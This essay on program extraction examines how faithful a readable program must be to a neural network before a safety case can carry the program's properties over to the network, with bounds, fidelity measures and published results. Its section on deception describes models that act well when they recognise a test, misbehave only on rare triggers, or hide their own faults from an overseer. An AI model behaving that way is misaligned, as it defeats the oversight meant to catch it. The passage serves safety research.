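# How faithful an extracted program must be to support a safety argument about a neural network

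## Extracted programs, fidelity and safety arguments

Program extraction means rewriting a trained neural network as a short program that people can read and run. It interests people who work on AI safety because a short program is far easier to check than a network. Someone who has read every line of the program can often say what it will never do. Whether they can conclude the same about the network depends on fidelity, which is how closely the program and the network agree. Researchers have not agreed on a numerical threshold for fidelity. The figures in use are conventions of particular papers, so it helps to check what purpose each was chosen for.

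### Networks and the programs extracted from them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), a study of how attackers copy other people's models, describes a network as a sequence of layers. Each layer applies a linear step, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a vector, and then a fixed non-linear step. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, which is the average prediction error over a set of examples. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over all examples. The loss on an example is zero if the network gives the correct answer probability 1, and about 0.69 if it gives it probability 0.5.

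Developers design this training process but not the procedure it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand that procedure either. One of its examples is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed value. People would do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect.

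That network was a transformer, the design used in today's language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and produces, at each position, a score for every token that might come next. A final step turns the scores into probabilities. The transformer computes the scores using two kinds of layer. An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it, and the other kind transforms each position separately.

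An extracted program is human-readable, executable code derived from a neural network (the original network) and meant to compute the same thing. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers, using a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. Their simplest case is a network trained to name the most frequent character in a string. Bakalova (2026) explains the extracted program line by line in a blog post of the same title. The first line averages all the tokens in the string with equal weight, which gives each character's share of the string. The next line passes those shares to the output, so the character with the largest share gets the highest score. For the string "babcba", the shares are one half for b, one third for a and one sixth for c, so the program outputs b.

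The program contains nothing else, so a reader can confirm in a minute that it never outputs a character that occurs less often than another. A reader cannot check the original network's parameters in the same way.

Much of the research on network internals studies circuits instead of programs. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. It shows which components matter but not what each one does. Huang and colleagues note that a circuit is also usually tied to inputs of one length and one template, whereas a program runs on strings of any length. A good deal of the measured evidence on fidelity comes from circuits, so it applies to extracted programs only by analogy.

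Extraction is still new, and the networks in question were small and had each learned a single artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program of this kind, although parts of one might. So somebody may want to make the argument below later for the systems that people most want safety arguments about.

### The argument from program to network

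A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and it spread to other safety-critical fields (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the argument, the evidence, the objective (a claim about outcomes, not about compliance with a standard) and the scope (the conditions under which the argument is valid).

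Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. In aerospace, they say, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the case. Safety cases for AI tend to start from a finished model and argue that nobody has found a fault in it. An extracted program is open to the same criticism because it comes from a finished model, so it can be only one piece of evidence in a safety case.

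Anthropic has sketched what a case resting mainly on interpretability might look like for a hypothetical future model. The sketch relies on monitoring internal features of the network and contains no extracted program. An extracted program would enter such a case through an argument of three lines:

1. The program P has property S.
2. The network M agrees with the program P.
3. Therefore the network M has property S.

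We can establish line 1 by reading the program or running an automatic checker on it. Line 2 is about fidelity, but "agrees" doesn't specify on which inputs, how closely or how often. If M and P give identical outputs on every input that S concerns, line 3 follows. Otherwise, we have to weaken line 3 to a conclusion that the actual level of agreement supports.

The character-counting program shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the network attends slightly more to later positions than to earlier ones. (This defect is invented; nobody has reported it.) On most strings, this doesn't change the answer. But on a string of 51 a's followed by 50 b's, the program answers a and the network may answer b. Line 1 is true and the network agrees with the program on nearly all strings, but it sometimes names the less frequent character.

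We can work out how much weaker the conclusion becomes when S is a condition on each output, such as "the answer is not harmful". If the program never violates S, the network can violate it only on inputs where the two disagree. The network's violation rate is therefore at most the disagreement rate, if both rates refer to the same distribution of inputs.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning to recurrent neural networks in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. These networks are an older design that processes a sequence one symbol at a time and, in their setting, accepts or rejects it. The obvious procedure, they write, is to extract a finite automaton (a small state machine) from the network, check the automaton against a specification and apply the result to the network. But they point out that a result of "property satisfied" is only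 as reliable as the automaton's approximation of the network, and that a violation found in the automaton may not occur in the network.

To fix this, they alternate between checking the automaton and testing it against the network. When their procedure ends with "property satisfied", they can prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the network wrongly accepts less than a share ε of strings drawn from a stated distribution. The user picks small values for ε and γ; both were 0.0005 in the experiments. The proof is the containment argument above, with one refinement. The specification only forbids accepting bad strings, so the network must not accept anything that the automaton rejects, but it can safely reject strings that the automaton accepts. What line 2 must guarantee therefore depends on S, and the argument may not need total agreement.

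The experiments also give some reason for caution about extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards. Across 138 specifications, that procedure found network errors in 30 cases, compared with 122 for plain random testing of the network and 109 for the alternating procedure. Unfaithful automata don't fully explain the low figure, because extraction was slow and every run stopped after ten minutes. The experiments also used small recurrent networks, not transformers.

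### Three standards of agreement

M(x) is the network's output on an input x, P(x) is the program's output, and D is a distribution of inputs, which specifies how likely each input is to come up.

*Average agreement* limits how often the two differ when inputs come from D:

Pr[M(x) ≠ P(x)] ≤ δ, for x drawn from D.

The left-hand side is the disagreement rate, and one minus it is the match accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity in this form, counting two outputs as the same if their top-ranked labels match. They add that the right D depends on the purpose. An attacker who wants a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original would measure fidelity on ordinary data, while one who plans to fool the original with doctored inputs would measure it on those inputs. The choice of D matters to safety reviewers too. In the counting example, a D full of near-ties would give a much lower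 match accuracy than a D of lopsided strings, even with the same network and program.

Matching top answers can hide a difference in confidence. For outputs that are probabilities, researchers therefore often use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(M(x) ‖ P(x)) = Σₖ Mₖ(x) · log(Mₖ(x) / Pₖ(x)),

where k runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows large where P gives a tiny probability to something that M makes likely. If the network puts 0.9 on "yes" and 0.1 on "no" while the program puts 0.6 and 0.4, their top answers match and the KL divergence is about 0.23. Averaged over D, this is again a measure of average agreement.

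*Worst-case agreement* drops the distribution and names a domain X, the exact set of inputs that the claim covers:

M(x) = P(x) for every x in X.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a program matches a network on every input in X. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, study two versions of this standard. Top-1 equivalence requires the highest-ranked answer to be the same for every input in X. ε equivalence requires the numerical outputs to lie within a distance ε of each other for every input in X, which still allows the top answer to change where two scores are nearly tied. They compare a validated network with a smaller, pruned version of it. The same definitions apply to a network and a program, but the methods of proof may not. Exact agreement on all of X implies perfect average agreement under every distribution over X. Perfect average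 agreement under a single distribution does not imply exact agreement on all of X, because rare disagreements may not affect the average.

*Agreement on safety-relevant inputs* concerns only the set R of inputs on which a wrong or deceptive output could cause the harm that the safety case is about. One can require either a low disagreement rate or no disagreement within R, using the two formulas above with R in place of the wider set. The restriction matters because R is often a tiny part of D. If R makes up 0.5% of D, a program could match the network on 99% of all inputs and still disagree with it on every input in R.

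The best-documented threshold for an extracted program looks modest against these definitions. Huang and colleagues count a program as faithful when its match accuracy reaches 90%, a figure they say they chose "based on common sense". That may be sensible for their purpose, which was to judge whether an extraction had worked. In the transfer argument, however, 90% match accuracy guarantees only that the network violates S on at most one in ten inputs from the test distribution, which few people would call a safety result.

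### Deception and the problem of showing absence

Safety researchers would most like to transfer the property that a network does not deceive. Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations, and false statements made without deceptive aim. Applying the definition requires claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals, and the paper warns that questions about these may have no determinate answer for current language models. *AI Deception* (2025) uses a functional definition that does not require intent, under which a system deceives if its signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system.

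Deception here means outputs intended to mislead the people who oversee the system, possibly only in rare circumstances. The intent distinguishes it from honest error. But agreement between M and P concerns only their outputs, so it can support applying to M a claim about P's outputs, such as "no false report to an overseer on inputs of this kind". A claim about the network's aims needs further support.

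A claim that a network never deceives must hold for every input in scope and every part of the network, whereas a single example is enough to show that it does deceive. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an essay on what interpretability tools would have to achieve, distinguishes understanding a chosen piece of a model from determining whether something exists anywhere in it. Deception is a difficult case of the second problem, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that its developers find very hard to simulate. Anthropic lists a related threat, which is that a model that can recognise a test might behave well during testing and differently once deployed. The inputs that would expose it are then missing from the distribution used for measurement.

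An extracted program of a few lines is attractive because a reader can confirm that it has no deceptive branch by reading all of it. The difficulty is then to show that the program matches the network. If the network misbehaves only on a trigger, a rare input condition that the test inputs do not contain, a program without any deceptive branch can match it perfectly on those tests. Extraction may even favour such a program, since the usual way to shorten a program is to delete whatever makes no noticeable difference on the inputs at hand.

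## Stating the claim and deciding what will run

We can't determine how faithful an extracted program must be until we know the exact claim about the network and which system people will use. They may run the extracted program in place of the network, or use it only as evidence about the network. A match accuracy of 99% may be ample for one combination of claim and system but nearly worthless for another.

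### Four claims about a network

A reviewer may want an extracted program to support any of the following:

- The network contains a mechanism of a stated kind (a presence claim).
- On inputs drawn from D, the network gives a bad output less often than a stated frequency q (a rate claim).
- The network never gives a bad output on any input in a domain X (an absence claim about outputs).
- The network contains no mechanism for deception (an absence claim about mechanisms).

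Presence claims are the easiest to support because one clear instance is enough. A network can contain a sorting mechanism and still make mistakes on long lists, so the claim can be true even if the network's outputs sometimes differ from a sorting program's. The 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues use suits this kind of claim.

But matching outputs can't establish a presence claim alone, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs for copying strings in which no pair of adjacent characters repeats. One builds a table of character triples, and the other only moves information between positions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a case where this mattered, involving COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be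 arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the simple model could have reproduced the scores through race even if COMPAS never used it. Evidence for a mechanism has to come from inside the network. Huang and colleagues have some of this evidence, because they start from the network's own parameters and delete parts while checking that the behaviour survives.

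A rate claim needs average agreement, measured on the distribution that the deployed system will meet.

An absence claim about outputs needs worst-case agreement on X, or at least a guarantee that the network is never bad where the program is fine. A perfect score on a sample does not establish either. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied small transformers designed to convert directly into Python code. One program, meant to report how often each symbol occurs in its input, got every sampled test sequence right but failed on seven copies of the symbol 4, an input within the range allowed in training. The program counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six, so it answered six. When they ran a sister model on all 335,922 inputs in the domain, it failed on 42, or about one in 8,000. They compared the programs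 with the correct answers, not with another network, but a sampled comparison of a program and a network can miss rare differences in the same way.

A claim that a mechanism is absent also concerns the network's internals, so even exact agreement on X does not settle it. The network might contain a deceptive mechanism that no input in X triggers. That may not matter if X includes every input the network will ever receive, but it starts to matter once someone uses the network on inputs outside X or trains it further.

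Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. They therefore sort claims by the evidence each requires. Behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or that bias stays within bounds, but showing the absence of deception or hidden objectives also requires evidence about internals. Theirs is a position paper, so it supports this sorting by argument rather than experiment. They add that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply the missing evidence on its own. An extracted program could contribute to that evidence only if it accounted for the network's whole computation, because the deceptive mechanism or hidden objective could be in any part it left out.

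### The bound for a rate claim

Suppose we can say of any output, given its input, whether it is bad. Take an input on which M gives a bad output. If P gives the same output, then P's output is bad too. If P gives a different output, then M and P disagree. There is no other possibility, so the inputs on which M is bad all lie among those on which P is bad or the two disagree. Adding the probabilities gives

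Pr(M bad) ≤ Pr(P bad) + Pr(M and P disagree),

where all three refer to the same D. The earlier argument about a program that never violates S is the special case in which Pr(P bad) is zero.

To support a rate claim, the right-hand side must be below q, so the disagreement rate must be below q − Pr(P bad). Suppose the claim is "fewer than 1 bad output in 10,000" and the program gives a bad output on 1 input in 40,000. Then the program and the network must disagree on fewer than 3 inputs in 40,000, which means a match accuracy above 99.9925%.

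At the 90% match accuracy considered earlier, even a perfect program gives a bound of 0 + 0.10. Reading the program more carefully can't lower this bound, because the whole 10% comes from cases where the network and the program disagree. A more careful derivation can't lower it either, because a network that gives a bad output in every such case would reach the bound exactly. We can't tell from match accuracy alone whether we have that network or one whose disagreements are all harmless.

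The disagreement rate should count complete answers, because harm usually comes from a complete answer. Huang and colleagues count a match only when the predictions agree at every scored position. A per-token figure can look far better than a per-answer figure. In the baseline experiments of Lee and colleagues, the best model for adding numbers got 75% of the tokens right but less than 3% of the complete answers. These figures are accuracies, not match accuracies, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

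### Leaving out harmless disagreements

The bound treats every disagreement as a possible disaster, which is often absurd. If the network writes "Hello" where the program writes "Hi", no one is worse off. We can do better by splitting the network's bad outputs according to what the program does on the same inputs:

Pr(M bad) = Pr(M bad and P bad) + Pr(M bad and P not bad).

The inputs on which both are bad are a subset of those on which P is bad, so

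Pr(M bad) ≤ Pr(P bad) + Pr(M bad and P not bad).

This is never worse than the original bound, because the two outputs must differ wherever M is bad and P is not. It can be much better. Suppose P's output is never bad, P and M disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs, and reviewers find M's output bad on 3 of those 1,000. Before allowing for sampling error, the estimate is then 0.03% instead of 10%.

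However, the reviewers needed a test for bad outputs to get the 3, and with that test they could have examined the network directly and ignored the program. When the program is never bad, it drops out of the calculation, because Pr(M bad and P not bad) equals Pr(M bad).

The program still saves the reviewers work. Where the network and the program agree, the network's output is as harmless as the program's, so the reviewers have to judge only the 1,000 disagreements instead of all 10,000 outputs. At 99% match accuracy, they would have to judge only 100. A program can also help reviewers find failures in groups. Khmelnitsky and colleagues often found a whole family of wrongly classified strings by following a loop in the extracted automaton, whereas random testing produces single strings.

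*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far seem insufficient alone. Without reliable labels, nobody can count the inputs on which the network deceives and the program does not. The original bound doesn't require labels for the network's outputs, only a comparison of the network's and program's outputs and a program simple enough to judge by reading. A safety case about deception will therefore probably have to rely on this more demanding bound, which requires very high fidelity.

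As a compromise, reviewers can excuse only the disagreements they are sure are harmless, such as differences in spacing, and count the rest as bad. The bound remains valid as long as they never excuse a bad output. They therefore need a test that recognises some harmless outputs with certainty, which is easier to build than one that recognises every deceptive output.

### Three ways to deploy the pair

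Both bounds assume that the network runs and the program serves only as evidence. There are two other arrangements, and fidelity plays a different role in each.

If the program runs alone, the rate of bad outputs is just Pr(P bad), with no term for the disagreement rate. A safety claim proved of the program holds for the deployed system because the program is the deployed system. If fidelity is low, the program may do the job less well than the network would have. Rudin favours this direction for high-stakes decisions. She writes that if an explanation agreed with a model completely, no one would need the original model, and she advises building an interpretable model from the start and using that.

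The remaining arrangement is to run both and withhold the output whenever they disagree. Every output the system releases is then equal to the program's, so

Pr(the system releases a bad output) = Pr(P bad and M agrees) ≤ Pr(P bad).

The network can block an output but can't add one. It serves mainly as an alarm, which may catch some of the program's mistakes and draw attention to unusual inputs. However, at 90% match accuracy the system withholds one output in ten, and someone has to decide how to handle those cases. If operators get tired of missing outputs and release the network's answers instead, they are trusting the network again, on the inputs where the program doesn't support its answers.

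This arrangement also assumes that withholding an output is safe, which is false for a program that steers a car. The network also influences which outputs are withheld. For example, a program might report faults to an overseer, while the network's output differs from the program's whenever the fault is the network's own. Every report that reaches the overseer would be true, but the overseer would never hear about the network's faults. The property S therefore has to cover withheld outputs as well as released ones.

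### Running the program in place of the network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) worked out the program-only arrangement for game-playing and control in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The rule it learns is called a policy. Their method, VIPER, turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Existing software can check decision trees far more quickly than networks.

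VIPER first records the situations the network encounters and the actions it takes, trains a tree on these records, and lets the tree play. A small error can lead the tree into situations the network would never have reached, and agreement measured on the network's own games doesn't show how the tree will act there. VIPER therefore records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, adds these records to the data, and trains a new tree. After a number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

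VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose more reward. To show why, Bastani and colleagues construct a small artificial problem with two copies of an optimal policy. One copy differs from the original in a single situation and earns no reward, while the other differs in all situations but one and earns within one point of the maximum. Choosing the copy with the lower disagreement rate would therefore select the one that earns nothing.

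For a toy version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues then used an automatic solver to check whether the tree could ever lose, and found that it could. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and might miss. They tried adding a node so that the tree took a safer action there and, separately, making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

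Bastani and colleagues planned to deploy the tree, so the counterexample was a real defect and the later proof was a real guarantee, within a simplified model of the game. They couldn't prove the same for the real Atari game because they had no exact description of how it behaves. The original network didn't have this fault, according to a footnote in the paper, but they couldn't tell whether it had others. If they had planned to deploy the network, the counterexample would have been a false alarm and the proof would have guaranteed nothing about the network.

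A faithful program can also copy the network's defects. On another task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, both the network and its tree earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable in the engineer's sense of settling towards its target. To get a provably stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to extract one from a different controller.

The loss of usefulness was small in these experiments. On a harder task, a simulated running animal called half-cheetah, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of about 4%. But that tree had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that people can't work through deep VIPER trees themselves, although a computer can always list the rules that led to an action. For such a tree, an automatic checker, rather than a reader, has to establish line 1 of the argument (that the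 program has property S). A tree can also approximate a network badly, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the resulting policy then performs badly too.

### Transformers built to become programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoid the problem of fidelity by restricting a transformer during training so that each part corresponds to a simple operation, such as copying a value from one position or looking up a result in a table. A fixed procedure then converts the trained transformer into a Python program that computes exactly the same function. They call these networks Transformer Programs.

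That guarantee covers only the final network. Early in training, each part uses a weighted mixture of several possible operations, and training gradually sharpens the mixture into a single choice. Lee and colleagues found that converting a mixed network into a program can lose much of the network's accuracy. In one run on addition, the mixed network answered 90.50% of test sequences correctly, while the program they extracted from the same checkpoint matched the right digits on 14.16%. Anyone who quotes a Transformer Program's accuracy should therefore say which version they tested.

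The program itself may still be wrong or hard to read. Lee and colleagues checked their best programs for nine small tasks. They translated each program into logical formulas for a solver, and where the solver was too slow, they ran the program on every input instead. They found no counterexample for three of the nine. One of these was the symbol-counting task, where all five models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly after being retrained with added examples of larger counts. These checks slow down quickly as inputs get longer. For one task, the solver took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and hadn't finished after eight hours on inputs of length eight. Some programs were also hard to read. Those for ranking symbols by frequency ran to more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could trace particular errors in them but did not recover the whole algorithm.

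*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does not use a network. Its software searches for a program that fits a set of labelled strings. The program is written in C-RASP, a small language for programs that count symbols, designed to capture what transformers can compute. A checker can then prove properties of the program for strings of every length. In one experiment, the program had to fit all the examples and accept no string that a given specification forbids. When the checker found a forbidden string that the program accepted, the software added it to the examples and searched again. This worked for 11 of 18 benchmark languages within a 300-second limit.

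Those programs have no original network to be faithful to. The checker could still be useful for extracted programs, since Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of their language expresses exactly the same functions as C-RASP. But the benchmarks are tiny formal languages, and C-RASP can't express even some simple ones, such as the set of strings with an even number of a's.

### When the program is much weaker than the network

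Friedman and colleagues found that their Transformer Programs did about as well as ordinary transformers on short inputs and on a task of finding names in news text. The programs fell behind as inputs grew longer and vocabularies larger, and in the hardest setting the gap in accuracy exceeded 50 percentage points. The researchers attribute this more to the training method than to the language of the programs, because for many of the tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

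A gap of that size would make the program a poor replacement. It would also make the program poor evidence about the stronger network. Whenever the network is right and the program is wrong, the two disagree, so

accuracy of M − accuracy of P ≤ Pr(M and P disagree).

If the network answers 95% of inputs correctly and the program 45%, they disagree on at least half of all inputs, so the original bound on the network's bad outputs is at least 50%. The network outperforms the program only on inputs where they disagree, and on those inputs the program can't be used to predict what the network will do.

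The same inequality gives some support to Rudin's advice. If the match accuracy is 99.99%, the network can be at most 0.01 percentage points more accurate than the program, so running the program alone loses almost no accuracy on average. But the few inputs on which the network does better could be the important ones, such as cases of a rare disease that only the network recognises. The safety claim might also concern only a small set of inputs, and a program could be faithful on those but perform badly on all others. In these cases there is still a reason to run the network and use the program as evidence.

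How much one loses by running the program instead of the network depends heavily on the task. Rudin reports that COMPAS predicts new arrests no better than a model with three rules about age and past crimes, and she had not yet encountered a high-stakes decision that required an opaque model. Her experience was mostly with tables of meaningful data, where simple models often do well. But Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, so running only such a program would probably lose most of what the model can do. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has discussed a halfway option, which is to run only the part of a network that one understands.

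## Measuring average agreement

If the network will be deployed and the program serves as evidence, bounding the rate of bad outputs requires knowing how often the two disagree. The simplest way to measure this is to run both on the same inputs and count the disagreements. Huang and colleagues did this for each program they extracted, so their results are a good guide to how faithful current extracted programs are. Much other research on explaining networks compares losses or probabilities instead, and a score of 90% on those measures can mean something very different from 90% agreement on outputs.

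### Translating a transformer exactly

Huang and colleagues first translate a transformer into a language they call D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. (RASP is an older language for describing what transformers can compute.) A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position's number. It has four kinds of operation:

- *select* scores how strongly each position should attend to itself and to each earlier position;
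- *aggregate* uses those scores to take a weighted average over positions;
- an *element-wise operation* transforms each position separately;
- *project* converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The translation works because each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total. The total at any layer is therefore a sum with one term for each route that information could have taken from the input, and D-RASP gives each route its own variable. For example, an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) in the first layer compares pairs of positions. Each position has a token and a position number, so the comparison takes four *select* lines. The head then averages the tokens and the position numbers, which takes two *aggregate* lines. A whole transformer with one layer and one head translates to 13 lines.

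Layer normalisation rescales the running total by its own standard deviation, which depends on all the terms together, so we can no longer follow each term separately. The method replaces the standard deviation with a fixed number, trained to change the outputs as little as possible. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement makes no difference, the D-RASP program computes exactly what the network computes. In practice it can make some difference, and they accept the replacement if the altered network still reaches 90% match accuracy with the original. The proof therefore shows that the program equals the altered network, but how closely the altered network follows the original has to be measured.

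### Making the program short enough to read

An exact translation is usually far too long to read. With four heads in each layer, each added layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and, because *select* lines compare pairs of variables, the number of lines by roughly a hundred. On the task of naming the most frequent character, a one-layer network translated to 56 lines and a four-layer network to 16,201,616, and pruning reduced both programs to three lines.

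Pruning attaches an adjustable switch to each connection in the network. Switching a connection off replaces what it carries with a constant, so it no longer passes on any information about the input. Training then adjusts the switches and constants to lower

KL(original ‖ pruned) + λ · (number of connections kept),

averaged over random inputs. The number λ sets the price of keeping a connection. A small λ gives a long program that follows the network closely, and a large λ gives a shorter and looser one. Nobody has to write out the 16 million lines, because the method prunes whole groups of routes before it splits the survivors into separate ones.

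Huang and colleagues try many values of λ and select the shortest program whose match accuracy is at least 90%. Their published figures therefore don't show the highest fidelity the method can reach. A reviewer who needed closer agreement could ask for a longer program from the same runs.

The pruned program still contains learned matrices and functions full of arbitrary numbers. The last step tries to replace each with a primitive, a simple standard part from a library. One primitive makes each position attend to the position just before it, and another makes it attend to positions that hold the same token. The method accepts a replacement matrix if match accuracy stays above 95% of what it was after pruning, so an accuracy of 0.92 can fall to just above 0.874 and the replacement still passes. If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers.

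Primitives replaced only 34% of the *select* operations in the published programs, 30% of the *project* operations and 19% of the element-wise operations that come from the network's non-attention layers. Someone has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs. The sorting program, for instance, contains an element-wise operation that is still a small learned network. Its published interpretation is that it picks out the largest entry, or signals the end of the list if no entry stands out. This may well be right, but it comes from running the operation on sample inputs, not from reading code. For a program like this, line 1 of the transfer argument (that P has property S) also rests partly on samples, although reading the program was supposed to make line 1 easy to establish.

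### How well the programs match

Huang and colleagues trained each network on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150. They say a network length-generalises if it gets at least 90% of the longest inputs right. They measured match accuracy on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. On the algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, the program matches the network if both rank the same token first at every position of the answer. On the formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule), the network outputs which symbols could come next, and the program must agree on every symbol at every position.

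Eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks had networks that length-generalised, and the method extracted programs from them. Of the 17 formal languages, 14 had such networks, and the method succeeded on 9. It failed on the networks that did not length-generalise. The networks for the other five of the 14 languages made no errors on the test strings at any length, so a network can be highly reliable on a simple task and still yield no program. One of these networks had learned a very simple rule, that a string of 0s and 1s may not contain three 0s in a row. In all five, the layer normalisation did something that a fixed number could not replace.

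The match accuracies of some individual programs were as follows.

| Task | After pruning | After primitives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Most frequent character (one-layer network) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three interleaved majorities (two-layer network) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Three interleaved majorities (four-layer network) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Counting between two numbers (one-layer network) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
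| Counting between two numbers (two-layer network) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Sorting | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Copying, no token repeated | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Copying, no adjacent pair repeated | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Copying backwards (two-layer network) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The final programs for the nine formal languages all scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Across all the programs, average match accuracy rose from 93% after the first stage of pruning to 95% at the end, but two of the programs in the table fell below the 90% threshold when primitives were introduced, one of them to 0.80. Anyone who reads the simplified version of such a program needs the match accuracy of that version. Simplifying can also raise match accuracy, as it did for the nested brackets, presumably because the network was already close to the simpler algorithm and pruning had made the match less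 exact.

An average agreement reported as 1.00 can be anything above 0.995 before rounding, so the program could disagree with the network on almost one input in 200. That is about 50 times too often to support a claim of fewer than one bad output in 10,000.

The program for copying strings without repeated tokens has a reported match accuracy of 0.94, which is lower than the other results suggest. After primitives, its accuracy on the task is 1.00, and the network copies more than 99% of strings correctly in every length range. Each string has only one correct copy, so the program and the network should agree on more than 98% of strings. The figures presumably come from different samples or scoring methods, and a reviewer would want to know which.

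Whether a program can be extracted from a network depends a good deal on chance in training. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight tasks, varying only the random seed. They could extract programs from 56 of the 80 networks, including all ten for sorting but only one for counting. At least three of the 56 did not length-generalise, so the link between extraction and length generalisation is strong but not perfect. A good result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained the same way.

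Measured agreement also depends on the choice of inputs. Six networks were nearly perfect on inputs up to length 50 and poor on the longest ones. When the researchers required a match only up to length 50, they could extract programs from three of these networks, while the other three stayed close to zero match accuracy with layer normalisation fixed. A program extracted this way need not match the network on longer inputs.

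Designing the network for extraction avoids some of these difficulties, as Friedman and colleagues did with their Transformer Programs. According to Huang and colleagues, *Weights to Code*, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), similarly extracts algorithms from a Discrete Transformer, a variant whose representations and attention weights are discrete. But such methods need a specially trained network, so they can't explain an ordinary transformer that is already trained.

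### Tokens and whole answers

Suppose a program and a network choose the same next token 99.9% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they agree throughout an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To agree on 99.99% of such answers, they would have to agree on about 99.99999% of tokens.

Real disagreements may not be independent, so the same per-token agreement could correspond to very different rates of agreement on whole answers. At one extreme, the program could differ from the network at every token of one answer in a thousand and match it on all the others, which gives 99.9% agreement on whole answers. At the other extreme, every answer could contain exactly one disagreement, which gives 0%.

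Answer length also varies by task, so the rows of the table above aren't directly comparable. The answer to a majority question is one token, while a sorted list is as long as its input. If a sorted list has 50 tokens and disagreements are independent across tokens, a match accuracy of 0.90 corresponds to about 99.8% agreement per token.

We also have to decide what text to give the network and the program as input. If each continues from its own output, one early difference changes the input at every later position. When both always pick their top-ranked token, we can feed the network's answer to the program and check that the program would have chosen the same token at every position. If so, they would also produce identical answers when run separately, because their inputs would match throughout.

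Language models often draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and then matching top choices isn't enough. KL divergence covers this case. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

|Pr(M bad) − Pr(P bad)| ≤ √(K / 2),

where K is the average KL divergence between the network's and the program's probabilities for complete answers, using natural logarithms. To get K, we add up the average divergences at each token along text that the network generates. A divergence of 0.0001 per token looks negligible, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 0.1, and the inequality then allows the two rates of bad outputs to differ by 22 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most 1 in 10,000, K must be no more than 0.00000002. The true difference may be much smaller than the inequality allows, but the KL figure alone can't show that.

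### Loss recovered and its baseline

Studies of circuits and other partial explanations often report how much of the network's performance survives when the explanation takes the network's place. The usual formula is

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_explanation) / (L_baseline − L_network) × 100%,

where each L is an average loss. The result is 100% if the explanation has the same loss as the network, and 0% if it does no better than the baseline. It can also be negative or exceed 100%.

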